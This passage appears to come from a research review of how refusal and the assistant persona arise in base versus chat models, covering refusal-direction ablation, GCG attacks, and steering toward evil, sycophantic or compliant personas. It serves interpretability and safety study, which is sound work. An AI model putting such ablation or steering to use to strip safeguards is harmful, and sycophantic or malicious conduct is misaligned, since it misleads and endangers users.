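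A further experiment tested what the chat model's refusals depend on by swapping activations between pairs of similar requests that called for opposite judgments. Swapping only the part along a harm direction reproduced 33% of the full swap's effect on refusal. Swapping 16 directions of moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments. This suggests that refusal in Olmo relies on a narrow signal of harm rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. However, with 42 pairs, the uncertainty interval for the paper's overall comparison of refusal and judgment included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusal seemed to draw on moral content as broadly as judgment did, so the link between refusal and moral judgment may differ between model families.

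Evidence that base models recognise harm also needs careful interpretation. In an exploratory study of Olmo-3-7B, Maruyama and Pace found that probes could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even near the start of pretraining, when the model had learned very little. Much of this early success disappeared when they reworded the test prompts, because the probes had been picking up vocabulary. The directions became useful for steering only later in pretraining. Those from late pretraining had a modest effect on refusals in the final chat model, and those from after post-training had a much larger effect.

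This is forward transfer in the same model for which Reblitz-Richardson reports a similarity of 0.155. The two studies computed their directions from different prompts, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the modest effect shows that harm-related directions from before post-training can retain some influence in the chat model.

### How directions move during post-training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a causal test of the refusal direction at each stage of an Olmo model's training. The base model refused few of the 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its direction had a negligible effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them, and ablating its direction reduced refusals. The directions from later stages stayed closely aligned with the final one, but ablation reduced refusals much more after preference training than after SFT alone.

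The Tulu model shows a similar weakness, since ablating its own direction left a 79% refusal rate. So the direction can stay nearly the same while the model's dependence on it grows. Cosine similarity would not show that change, just as it can fail to show that directions that look different share an effect.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models themselves, so we know which base model each fine-tuned model came from. They trained each one in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, a form of preference training. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The SFT and ORPO directions remained closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning examples. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions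 in late layers fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

The ORPO models were trained on a partly different set of prompts, so the training method may not explain all of the difference. The study also didn't test the base directions in the fine-tuned models. Still, its results make it doubtful that a base model contains a single refusal direction that chat training simply strengthens. The chat model's refusal direction depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

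A refusal direction can also remain useful after the best layer and token position for finding it have changed. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied chat models that others had fine-tuned further on medicine, law or finance. They call the original chat model the "base model", but it had already been through safety training. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best refusal direction moved from layer 14 to layer 13, and from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from the end.

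Chhabra and colleagues then changed the weights W of the attention and MLP outputs in one layer so that the layer wrote more strongly along a direction r:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

For an input x, this adds α(rᵀWx) r to the layer's output, so it has no effect if the output has no component along r. They tried both the older direction and the new one at both layers, and attacked each resulting model with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. Before the change, 31% of these attacks succeeded.

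| Direction | At the new layer | At the old layer |
|---|---|---|
| From the original chat model | 4% | 20% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 25% | 27% |

The older direction worked best when applied at the new layer. Testing it only at its original layer would have underestimated it, and extracting a new direction from the fine-tuned model would have produced a worse one. However, on one of the other attack measures, every edited version did slightly worse than the unedited model, and this comparison covers a single model. Fine-tuning a chat model on medical text is also a smaller change than turning a base model into a chat model. Still, in forward transfer too, the base direction from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B might have worked better at another layer of the Instruct model.

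Refusal directions can also persist through safety training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tracked several that emerged at different stages of its own training method. In the final version of Llama3-8B, three of these directions could each still reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 10%, so a newer refusal direction doesn't necessarily disable an older one.

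### What the two sets of results allow one to say

The best evidence for inheritance comes from Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Ablating the chat model's refusal direction eliminated nearly all of the base model's refusals, and ablating the base model's direction eliminated most of the chat model's. Refusals in both models therefore depend on overlapping parts of the activation space.

In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the chat model's refusal direction stops the base model from refusing, but ablating the base model's direction has little effect on the chat model. The two models could still use the same mechanism, because the base model's refusals may be much easier to stop. Suppose that a model refuses when the signal along its own direction exceeds 1, and that this signal is 1.2 in the base model and 6 in the chat model. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating either one leaves 1 − 0.5², or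 75%, of the signal along the other. The base model's signal would drop to 0.9, so it would comply, while the chat model's would drop only to 4.5, so it would still refuse. At Olmo's similarity of 0.155, however, ablation would remove only about 2% of the signal, so this explanation requires much more overlap than Olmo shows.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts points in a different direction after post-training, and the chat model depends on its new direction far more than the base model depends on its own. This is a good reason not to use a base model's refusal vector in place of the chat model's. But it doesn't establish that post-training built refusal from scratch, because no one has shown that the base vectors in these two models capture what the base models' refusals depend on.

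Post-training therefore makes refusal frequent and reliable, and in several models it also changes the direction that controls refusal. Some of what the chat model uses to refuse already exists in the base model, at least in Qwen and probably in Gemma. A more decisive test would use the same prompt format in the base and chat models, compute directions at the request and at the start of the reply, include several kinds of refusal, and ablate each direction in both models across a range of layers.

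## Is the assistant persona already present in base models, and from when?

In most conversations, chat models play a polite, helpful AI character that researchers call the Assistant, and refusing is only one of its habits. The persona selection model is the hypothesis that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects one of them. If that is right, a base model already represents something like the Assistant, and researchers comparing it with the chat model shouldn't count that representation as new.

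Two studies looked for such representations in activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped hundreds of characters in chat models and checked whether base models organise them the same way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four character traits from the first days of a model's training to the end of post-training.

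### Finding the Assistant among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to bard, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, the instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation starts. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, and so gave 1,200 answers per role.

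A judge model then labeled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the chat model played the role but still called itself an AI), or no role-play. The team computed role vectors by averaging the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the usable answers. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

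The team used principal component analysis to see how the role vectors differ. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was much the same in all three models, with bohemians, bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other.

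The team also had each model answer the questions as itself. On the first component, this default Assistant lay almost at the edge of the range that the roles covered, only 3% of the way in from the professional end. On the next nine components it lay well inside the range. The Assistant is therefore extreme in one main respect, and the team turned this into a definition of the Assistant Axis:

$$a = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

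Here μ_default is the mean activation of the default Assistant, and μ_roles is the mean of the role vectors from fully played roles. At the middle layer, the Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction rather than the first component, because the first component in another model might capture something else.

Steering chat models along the Axis changed what they wrote. When a system prompt tells Qwen to be an economist, it normally answers a question about its origins by naming its developer, Alibaba. Steering its activations away from the Assistant end made it write that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt asked them to play a harmful character.

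The Axis depends on the list of roles as well as on the Assistant. Because the list contains prophets, wraiths and tricksters, the subtraction gives a direction that points away from mysticism and drama. If the list had contained only nurses, accountants and engineers, the direction would probably have been more related to being an AI and less to being professional. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the Assistant with sparse autoencoders, computes a similar contrast from four personas. In its steering tests, the effect varied with the layer of the intervention and showed no steady trend across layers, so a result from one middle layer may not carry over to others.

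### A base model reads the chat model's answers

Google has released the base version of Gemma 2 27B, so Lu and colleagues could repeat the analysis on it. They gave it the chat model's role-play answers instead of asking it to play the roles, recorded its activations on that text, and computed role vectors and components as before.

The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The team calls the components nearly identical and concludes that base models probably already have these axes, inherited from the pretraining corpus. The angles between the components, about 22, 30 and 34 degrees, are small for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but they show some change.

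The team also reports that each role's vector in the base model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same role's vector in the chat model. This figure sounds like stronger evidence, but it may be weaker. A role vector is an average activation, and every average contains whatever is common to all the answers. Lu and colleagues subtracted this shared part before they computed the components. If they left it in when they compared individual roles, it could account for most of the similarity. Suppose that the shared part has length 10 and the part specific to the role has length 1, and that the specific parts in the two models are at right angles:

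$$\frac{(10, 1, 0)\cdot(10, 0, 1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

The two vectors look almost the same even though everything specific to the role has changed, so the components are the better evidence.

Even these results are limited, because the chat model wrote all the text. Its answers as the Assistant read like a help page and its answers as a ghost read like gothic fiction, so a base model could represent the two differently just by distinguishing genres. The match between base and chat Gemma also may not reflect a close relationship between the two models. The first components of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, which come from three different developers, also ranked the roles in much the same order, with correlations above 0.92, so some of the agreement between base and chat Gemma may come from the roles themselves.

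Still, the result counts against the idea that post-training created the layout. The largest contrast in the base model's activations was between the Assistant and the more theatrical characters, even though the model had never been post-trained. Like a successful probe, this is evidence of an inherited representation, but it doesn't show that the base model would write as the Assistant or that it uses the Axis when generating a character's speech.

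### Steering base models towards the Assistant

Lu and colleagues came closer to testing whether base models use the Axis by steering two of them, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the Axis from the matching chat model. Because base models don't reliably take turns in a dialogue, they gave the models the beginning of a self-description to continue. Three of these openings were about the speaker's purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about character, such as "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength and used a judge model to sort them into categories.

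As the team steered towards the Assistant end, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and others in supportive or professional jobs. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell considerably in both models, and speakers more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

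The team infers that the Axis mainly inherits from helpful and harmless human characters in the base model, and that it acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. If this is right, the chat model's direction has a counterpart in the base model that resembles a good counsellor more than a chatbot, and post-training does more than switch on a ready-made Assistant character.

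Like Kissane and colleagues' steering results on refusal, this doesn't show that the base model ever produces the vector itself. Lu and colleagues report no ablation in base models, which would help settle this. Their description of the experiment also doesn't mention a control with random directions, which would show how much the mix of jobs changes under any steering of the same strength.

The decline in religious purposes may also have an explanation that doesn't involve the Assistant. The Axis points away from the average of a set of characters that includes prophets and other mystical figures, so adding it should make spiritual language less likely regardless of what it points toward.

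The evidence that the link with AI came later is also indirect. The judge sorted statements of purpose into ten categories, including coaching, medicine, religion and family roles, but none for an AI or a chatbot. "My job is to answer users' questions as a virtual assistant" would probably have gone under "other". The team chose the categories after summarising the continuations, so they would presumably have noticed many chatbots, but a small increase could have gone unrecorded. Base models are a side question in *The Assistant Axis*, and its abstract on the ICML 2026 website doesn't mention them.

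### When a model starts to write as an AI

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tests for the persona more directly, by examining what models write about their own minds. It covers 32 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and the three versions its developer released after successive stages of post-training. Šekrst gave each checkpoint ten questions about inner life in five framings. Some framings were direct questions, and one was a story to continue in which someone questions a chatbot. She sampled 25 continuations for each combination of question and framing, for a total of 1,250 texts per checkpoint.

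After one billion tokens of pretraining, the model never wrote in the first person as an AI. By 147 billion tokens it sometimes did, but the number did not grow further over the rest of the four trillion tokens, staying between 6 and 45 texts out of 1,250. About three quarters of these texts came from the story framing. The base model mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations, with phrases like "the chatbot replied". It had thus learned to write about chatbots and could supply a chatbot's lines in a story, but it rarely wrote as one otherwise.

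SFT changed this at once:

| OLMo 2 1B after | First-person AI references, with chat template | Without chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 1.8% |
| SFT | 31.1% | 7.1% |
| Preference training | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Final stage | 33.8% | 5.2% |

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data contained about 0.65 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the pretraining corpus, but it was full of replies in which the speaker is an AI. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the SFT data, compared with 0.28 in a close stand-in for the model's pretraining corpus.

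The column without the template matters for model diffing because most of the difference between the base and post-trained models disappeared when both received plain text. If the base model gets plain text and the chat model gets its template, the rate rises from 1.8% to 33.8%. If both get plain text, it rises from 1.8% to 5.2%. This suggests that SFT tied an existing chatbot character to the start of the model's turn more than it made the model write as an AI everywhere.

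OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than the models that Lu and colleagues steered, and all the questions concerned consciousness and feelings. A base model might take on the role of an AI more readily if it were larger, or if someone asked it for help with an ordinary task such as a spreadsheet. But the result is consistent with the view that the Assistant's professional manner has precursors in the base model, while its habit of speaking as an AI comes mostly from post-training.

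Some developers train this habit deliberately. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company first trained its model on example conversations about the model's identity, half with the company's own system prompt and half with a generic one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for remaining "Beam, a helpful AI assistant trained by Reflection" when users asked who it was or tried to persuade it to adopt another identity. A base model could have learned that name from pretraining only if the data already described Beam.

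### Four traits from the start of pretraining

Lu and colleagues tested finished base models, so they couldn't tell when the contrast between characters first appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues were able to study when individual traits appeared because the developer of OLMo-3-7B has published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They chose 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them from early in training.

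They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. Earlier researchers had computed persona vectors in chat models by using a system prompt to tell the model to be evil or to be harmless. A base model isn't trained to follow such instructions, so they described a character called Alex and let the model continue the text. In one description Alex means to cause harm and enjoys it, and in its counterpart he has a strong moral compass. An unfinished sentence about a situation follows the description, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

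Unlike in the Gemma comparison, the base model wrote the text here. A judge model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector v is the mean activation over the continuations that show the trait, minus the mean over those that show its opposite.

Activations grow a great deal over pretraining, so a push that is large for an early checkpoint may be negligible for a late one. The team therefore scaled each vector to the model that they steered:

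$$\tilde h = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here μ is the typical length of that model's activations at the chosen layer, and c is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. Most of the OLMo pretraining tests used c = 0.5, which is a strong intervention. The outcome was the change in the trait score on 20 neutral situations not used to compute the vector.

Useful vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. A checkpoint at 21 billion tokens was given a sentence to continue about how Alex would deal with business competitors. It wrote that he would produce things nobody else could when it was not steered, and that he would have to kill the competitors when it was steered with the evil vector.

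The 0.22% figure is an upper limit on when the representations form, because at earlier checkpoints the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so the method had nothing to average. The four traits also didn't all appear at the same time. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. The team suggests this is because evil characters are common online and simple to imitate, while jokes need a command of language that the base model was still acquiring.

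The team ran two controls to check whether any push that large would produce odd or malicious text. They steered with random directions, and they steered with vectors recomputed after randomly swapping the labels "shows the trait" and "shows the opposite". Neither control had much effect on the trait scores, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

Midtraining can't explain a vector that already works at 13 billion tokens, because OLMo's midtraining starts only after more than five trillion. Testing only the finished base model would leave midtraining as a possible explanation for its assistant-like features.

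### The same trait, but a different direction

The vector for a trait at the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining. Vectors from later checkpoints were steadily more similar to the final one. The vectors changed little from one checkpoint to the next, and changed less as training went on, but these gradual changes added up to a change in most of the direction over the whole of pretraining.

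Early vectors nevertheless steered the finished base model, because steering requires only some overlap with the final direction. With c = 0.5, a vector whose similarity with the final direction is 0.3 pushes activations along it by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of their typical length. The rest of the push is perpendicular to that direction. A random vector has a similarity close to zero, so it produces almost no push along the final direction.

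Vectors can also have low similarity when they come from the same point in training. For the evil trait, the team computed vectors from short dialogues and from stories, as well as from descriptions of Alex. All three came from the finished base model, but every pair had a similarity below 0.5. Each vector could still make the model write more malicious text in the other two formats. As with refusal directions, vectors that look quite different can share enough to have similar effects. Changing the prompt format can also change a vector almost as much as trillions of tokens of training.

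The content of the trait also changed over pretraining. The team had a judge model sort the evil continuations by motive. Harm as a means to an end was the most frequent throughout, but cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. Among the sycophantic continuations, those that avoided addressing a problem directly became rarer. So the evil vector represents a somewhat different mixture of behaviour at each checkpoint. The mixture also depends on the choice of prompts, so these shifts describe the vectors this method finds and perhaps not everything the model represents about evil.

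### What SFT and preference training did to the traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added the vectors from pretraining to three post-trained versions of OLMo-3-7B: the model after SFT, after preference training with DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The vectors still worked in all three, including some from very early checkpoints, and those from later checkpoints generally worked better.

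The vectors' effects changed from stage to stage. After SFT, the evil, sycophantic and humorous vectors had a larger effect than in the base model, and only the impolite vector had a smaller one. DPO then reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

The team attributes the drop in impoliteness to the SFT examples, which are written in a polite tone. Nearly every example trains the model against rudeness, whatever its subject, but an answer about tax forms or Python does little to make the model harder to push towards cruelty.

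The team suggests that the traits that rose are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but this can't be quite right for the transfer test, where all the vectors came from the base model. More likely, SFT made the traits easier to *express*. The same vector may produce more recognisable sycophancy in a model that answers questions clearly and keeps to the point than in a base model that drifts off topic. The prompts may also have contributed, because the team tested the post-trained models in their chat format and the base model with unfinished sentences. The difference between the base model and the SFT model therefore mixes the effects of training and prompt format.

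The fall at DPO doesn't have this problem, since both models used a chat format. It also fits the design of DPO, which takes pairs with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same prompt, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to reply y, π_SFT(y) is the probability under the SFT model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls if the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was after SFT, or if the rejected one becomes less likely. When the rejected replies are harmful or flattering, the loss directly favors making them less likely, which SFT on good examples alone doesn't do.

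These results measure the difference between the steered and unsteered scores, although the team describes them as the suppression of personas. Suppose that the SFT and DPO models both score 2 for evil without steering, and that the vector raises the SFT model's score to 42 and the DPO model's to 17. The effect has fallen from 40 points to 15, although the two models are equally harmless in ordinary use. In OLMo, DPO reduced how far the vector can push the model. Preference training also changed how strongly OLMo's refusal direction affects its output.

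### Does post-training only adjust the strength?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume", and that analyses of a base model carry over to its chat model. This would be convenient for model diffing, because a researcher could find the traits in the base model and then measure only how strongly the model expresses them after each later stage.

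The steering results show only that a direction from pretraining can still influence the trait after post-training. They don't show that the chat model's own direction for the trait is the same one, because the study's cosine comparisons end with the finished base model. They also don't show that the chat model depends on the old direction, because the team added vectors but didn't ablate them. Adding a direction can work even when ablating it has no effect, as with the base model's refusal direction in the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B.

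Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared the geometry of one of the four traits, sycophancy, before and after post-training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B themselves to be more or less sycophantic, with SFT or DPO, so both methods had the same starting model and training data on the same subject. In each model they identified a small subspace, spanned by several directions, that separates sycophantic replies from others. They then measured its overlap with the base model's subspace on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

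| Training from the base model | Overlap, more sycophantic | Overlap, less sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.94 | 0.94 |

DPO mostly preserved the subspace, which is consistent with it changing the strength of an existing representation. SFT rotated the subspace by more than 20 degrees on average. When DPO followed SFT, the usual order in practice, the subspace did not return to its base-model position. A chat model trained with both may therefore represent sycophancy somewhat differently from its base model, even if DPO changed little.

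Wang, Yang and colleagues call the effect of SFT "rewriting", which is a strong word for an overlap of almost 0.8. The base model's subspace still separated the two kinds of reply in the SFT models 81% to 97% as well as those models' own subspaces did. Training that targets a single trait may also move its representation more than a developer's general SFT does. Still, the result makes the word "only" hard to defend.

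The replication by Moskvoretskii and colleagues on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, adds another exception. Much of what was found in OLMo held: persona vectors worked from the earliest available checkpoint, became more similar to their final form over time, and mostly transferred to the chat model, which was generally easier to steer than OLMo's. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of the 15-trillion-token run had almost no effect on evil in the chat model. Studying a checkpoint from before that point would therefore have revealed little about how to steer this trait in the released assistant.

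Apertus can't confirm the two most specific OLMo results. Its first public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so it can't show how much earlier the vectors form. The Apertus experiments also used only the final chat model, not versions from separate training stages, so the evidence that suppression happens at DPO still comes from OLMo alone.

Post-training can also add traits that don't seem to come from any character in the pretraining data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. Many of these traits were arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. According to the paper, these quirks are unlikely to correspond to a coherent persona from pretraining. The pretraining data presumably included bees and characters with odd habits, but the link between these quirks and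 the Assistant was new.

### Traits are not yet a character

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is closer to a particular combination of traits from pretraining than to a newly built representation. Their experiments make this plausible but don't test it. Of the traits they traced, evil, sycophancy and impoliteness are mostly ones developers don't want the Assistant to have, and humour is at best a minor part of it. Lu and colleagues found that in Qwen, the traits closest to the Assistant end of the Axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, but the pretraining study didn't trace any of these.

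Even a complete list of the Assistant's traits would not fully describe the persona. If a base model has one direction for politeness and another for expertise, every character in its training data has a position along both, whether that character is a rude surgeon or a courteous beginner. A polite expert has a position too, but that doesn't mean the model represents polite experts as a distinct type or predicts that one will appear after a question. The persona also includes facts, such as being an AI and having a developer, which are not positions on a scale.

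Neither of the two main studies traced the Assistant Axis through pretraining. Lu and colleagues examined the Assistant in fully trained base models, using text or vectors from chat models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed pretraining from near the beginning, using the base model's own text, but they studied four separate traits rather than the Assistant. A direct test would have each OLMo checkpoint write its own text for helpful advisers, chatbots and ghosts, compute the contrast between these characters, and compare it with the final chat model's Axis.

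## Why do base models contain refusals and assistant-like characters?

A base model learns by predicting text, so its refusals and assistant-like characters must come from that text. People refuse requests in forums, novels and emails. Since late 2022, the web has also contained conversations with ChatGPT, including its refusals. Some developers deliberately add instructions and answers to the pretraining data. Some also remove unsafe text, which can make refusals a larger share of what remains.

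These explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences for model diffing. A base model may have learned to refuse from ordinary text, such as novels and forums, or from ChatGPT's answers, which reflect OpenAI's post-training. In the second case, someone comparing the base model with its own chat model would attribute refusal to pretraining, although another company's post-training had produced it first.

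### Refusals from before ChatGPT

The best evidence that older text is enough to produce refusals comes from models whose training data predates ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 and the base version of Llama-2-7B both refused some harmful requests, and Llama-2-7B's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, trained on a public text collection from 2020 called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the request and the labels "User" and "Assistant".

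A member of Kissane's team later guessed that base models refuse so much because people online very often write that they can't help or don't know how to do something. This guess fits LLaMA 1's "incompetent refusals". It is a weaker explanation of why base models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, since people are also ignorant about harmless things. That difference probably also requires training data in which people decline requests because they are dangerous or wrong.

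These models show that a base model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT's transcripts. They can't show how much the transcripts add in newer models, because the older models also differ in capability and in the rest of their data. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so its 13% may reflect weak language skills as much as a lack of refusals in the Pile. Text from before ChatGPT also contains chatbots, including Siri, Alexa and decades of fictional robots.

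### The jump from 13% to 100%

Pythia seldom refused harmful requests when given a shorter prompt, but it refused every one when the prompt began with Vicuna's system prompt. That system prompt presents the speaker as a helpful, polite AI assistant and doesn't mention safety or refusing. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so Pythia had already learned to write refusals during pretraining.

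One way to understand the jump is to treat the model's prediction as an average over the characters who might be speaking:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{refusal} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a polite AI assistant always refuses harmful requests and no other speaker does. A 13% refusal rate with the short prompt then means there is a 13% chance that the speaker is the polite assistant, and the system prompt makes this certain. Real characters are less consistent, but this simplified case shows how describing the speaker can change the refusal rate without teaching the model anything new.

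The test is too small to establish this. Many of the refusals were incompetent, and there is no reported refusal rate for harmless requests under the same system prompt. If Pythia would also refuse to explain how to bake bread, the prompt made it unhelpful in general. The longer prompt may also have led Pythia to produce less nonsense, so that more of its answers were clear enough to count as refusals.

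### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this dependence on the speaker into a general account of AI assistants. The authors, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers. In their formal statement, Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, or characters, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Post-training examples then serve as evidence about it. If the Assistant gives answer y to input x in an example, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and the others lose it:

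$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a base model gives 40% probability to a careful Assistant, who refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 60% to a careless one, who refuses 10%. Its overall refusal rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. One training example of a refusal raises the careful Assistant's probability to 86% and the refusal rate to 79%. A second raises the rate to 89%. Actual training needs far more examples, but in this example refusal becomes much more common without any new character. The rate can't rise above 90%, because changing the probabilities of the existing characters can't alone make any of them more careful.

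According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, post-training refines the Assistant roughly within the space of existing personas. For refusal, this has several testable implications:

- A base model should refuse more often when the prompt suggests a scrupulous speaker, and less often when the label "Assistant" becomes "Henchman".
- Training that makes the Assistant more conscientious should increase refusals even if it contains no harmful requests.
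- A chat model should refuse less when something pushes it towards a more compliant character.

Zhong and Li (2026) provide some support for the third explanation in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They steered two chat models towards a compliant persona, and refusals fell sharply. Removing the persona direction in certain late layers largely restored refusals, while removing a random direction didn't. The persona direction was closer to perpendicular to the refusal direction than opposite to it, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. They conclude that the models still compute a refusal signal but that the persona determines whether it reaches the output. However, many of the answers that replaced refusals were incoherent, so the steering did more than make the persona compliant. The study also didn't include base models, so the dependence on persona could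 come from post-training.

Other evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without any dialogue format. A model that only predicted the rest of the document would continue the list, but Claude always changed the subject. Marks and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the Assistant's traits may affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They also note that some internal features specific to chat models concern refusal.

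The persona selection model is hard to refute with findings like these, because it allows post-training to teach new abilities as long as the language model still treats them as the Assistant's. Even a chat model whose refusal direction differs greatly from its base model's could fit this account.

*The Persona Selection Model* cites as support the finding that models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general, since malicious people write insecure code. In a related objection under a forum version, a reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the opposite result would have counted as support too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked malicious rather than careless, and that he wouldn't have counted the opposite result as support. The reader still wanted predictions made in advance.

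The objection applies to refusal too. If base models had never refused, a defender of the persona selection model could have said that scrupulous assistants were rare in the pretraining data and that post-training had selected one anyway. So the refusals that Kissane and colleagues found are compatible with the model but not a severe test of it. A better test would be to replace "Assistant" with a range of other labels, after writing down the expected ranking.

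### Text by and about chatbots

The persona selection model doesn't specify which documents taught a base model about assistants, but in newer models some of them were about ChatGPT. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model, step by step, with those of its chat model. With half the layers replaced, the combined model followed instructions but kept the base model's direct style. When asked who had trained it, the combined model answered in the early stages that it was ChatGPT, by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

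Dumas and colleagues suggest that the chat model's layers represent being a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers turn this into "ChatGPT" because of what they learned in pretraining. They qualify this with "presumably" and report the result only in a footnote, without counts. If they are right, Gemma's pretraining data contained enough about ChatGPT to make it the default chatbot. But news articles could have had that effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the data included ChatGPT's conversations, let alone that Gemma learned to refuse from them. Nobody trained the combined model as a whole, so its answers also may not reflect how either original model works.

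Typical chatbot phrases seem to be rare in at least one corpus. At the rate Šekrst measured for OLMo 2 1B, "as an AI language model" would occur about 1,100 times in four trillion tokens of pretraining. This may be enough for a model to learn the phrase, but it is a tiny part of the data. The count excludes chatbot transcripts that don't contain the phrase, and other developers' corpora may contain more chatbot text.

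The wording of refusals is further, weaker evidence. Many refusals from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models resembled a chat model's, while LLaMA 1's were blunt. Chatbot text could explain this difference in style even if all three models learned to refuse from older human text. Instruction data could also explain it, at least for Qwen.

Descriptions of AI in pretraining text can influence the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of pretraining text that describes AIs behaving well or badly. The assistants they later made from these models behaved correspondingly better or worse. However, they measured behaviour after post-training and didn't trace refusals in a base model to particular documents.

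### Instruction data and model-written text

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that Qwen2's pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to improve instruction following, "similar to previous Qwen models". The developers also used existing Qwen models to filter out poor text and to write new pretraining text. The instruction data probably explains why the Qwen 1.5 base model could work with an unmodified chat template, although the report doesn't specify which earlier models received such data, or how much.

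It is less clear whether this data taught Qwen to refuse. "Multi-task" could mean translation, summarising and question answering, with no harmful requests. *Qwen2 Technical Report* lists safety among the subjects of the post-training examples but doesn't mention it for the instruction data in pretraining. Even harmless examples could have contributed to refusals by teaching the base model that a helpful, polite character answers instructions. In Pythia, a description of such a character was enough to bring out refusals.

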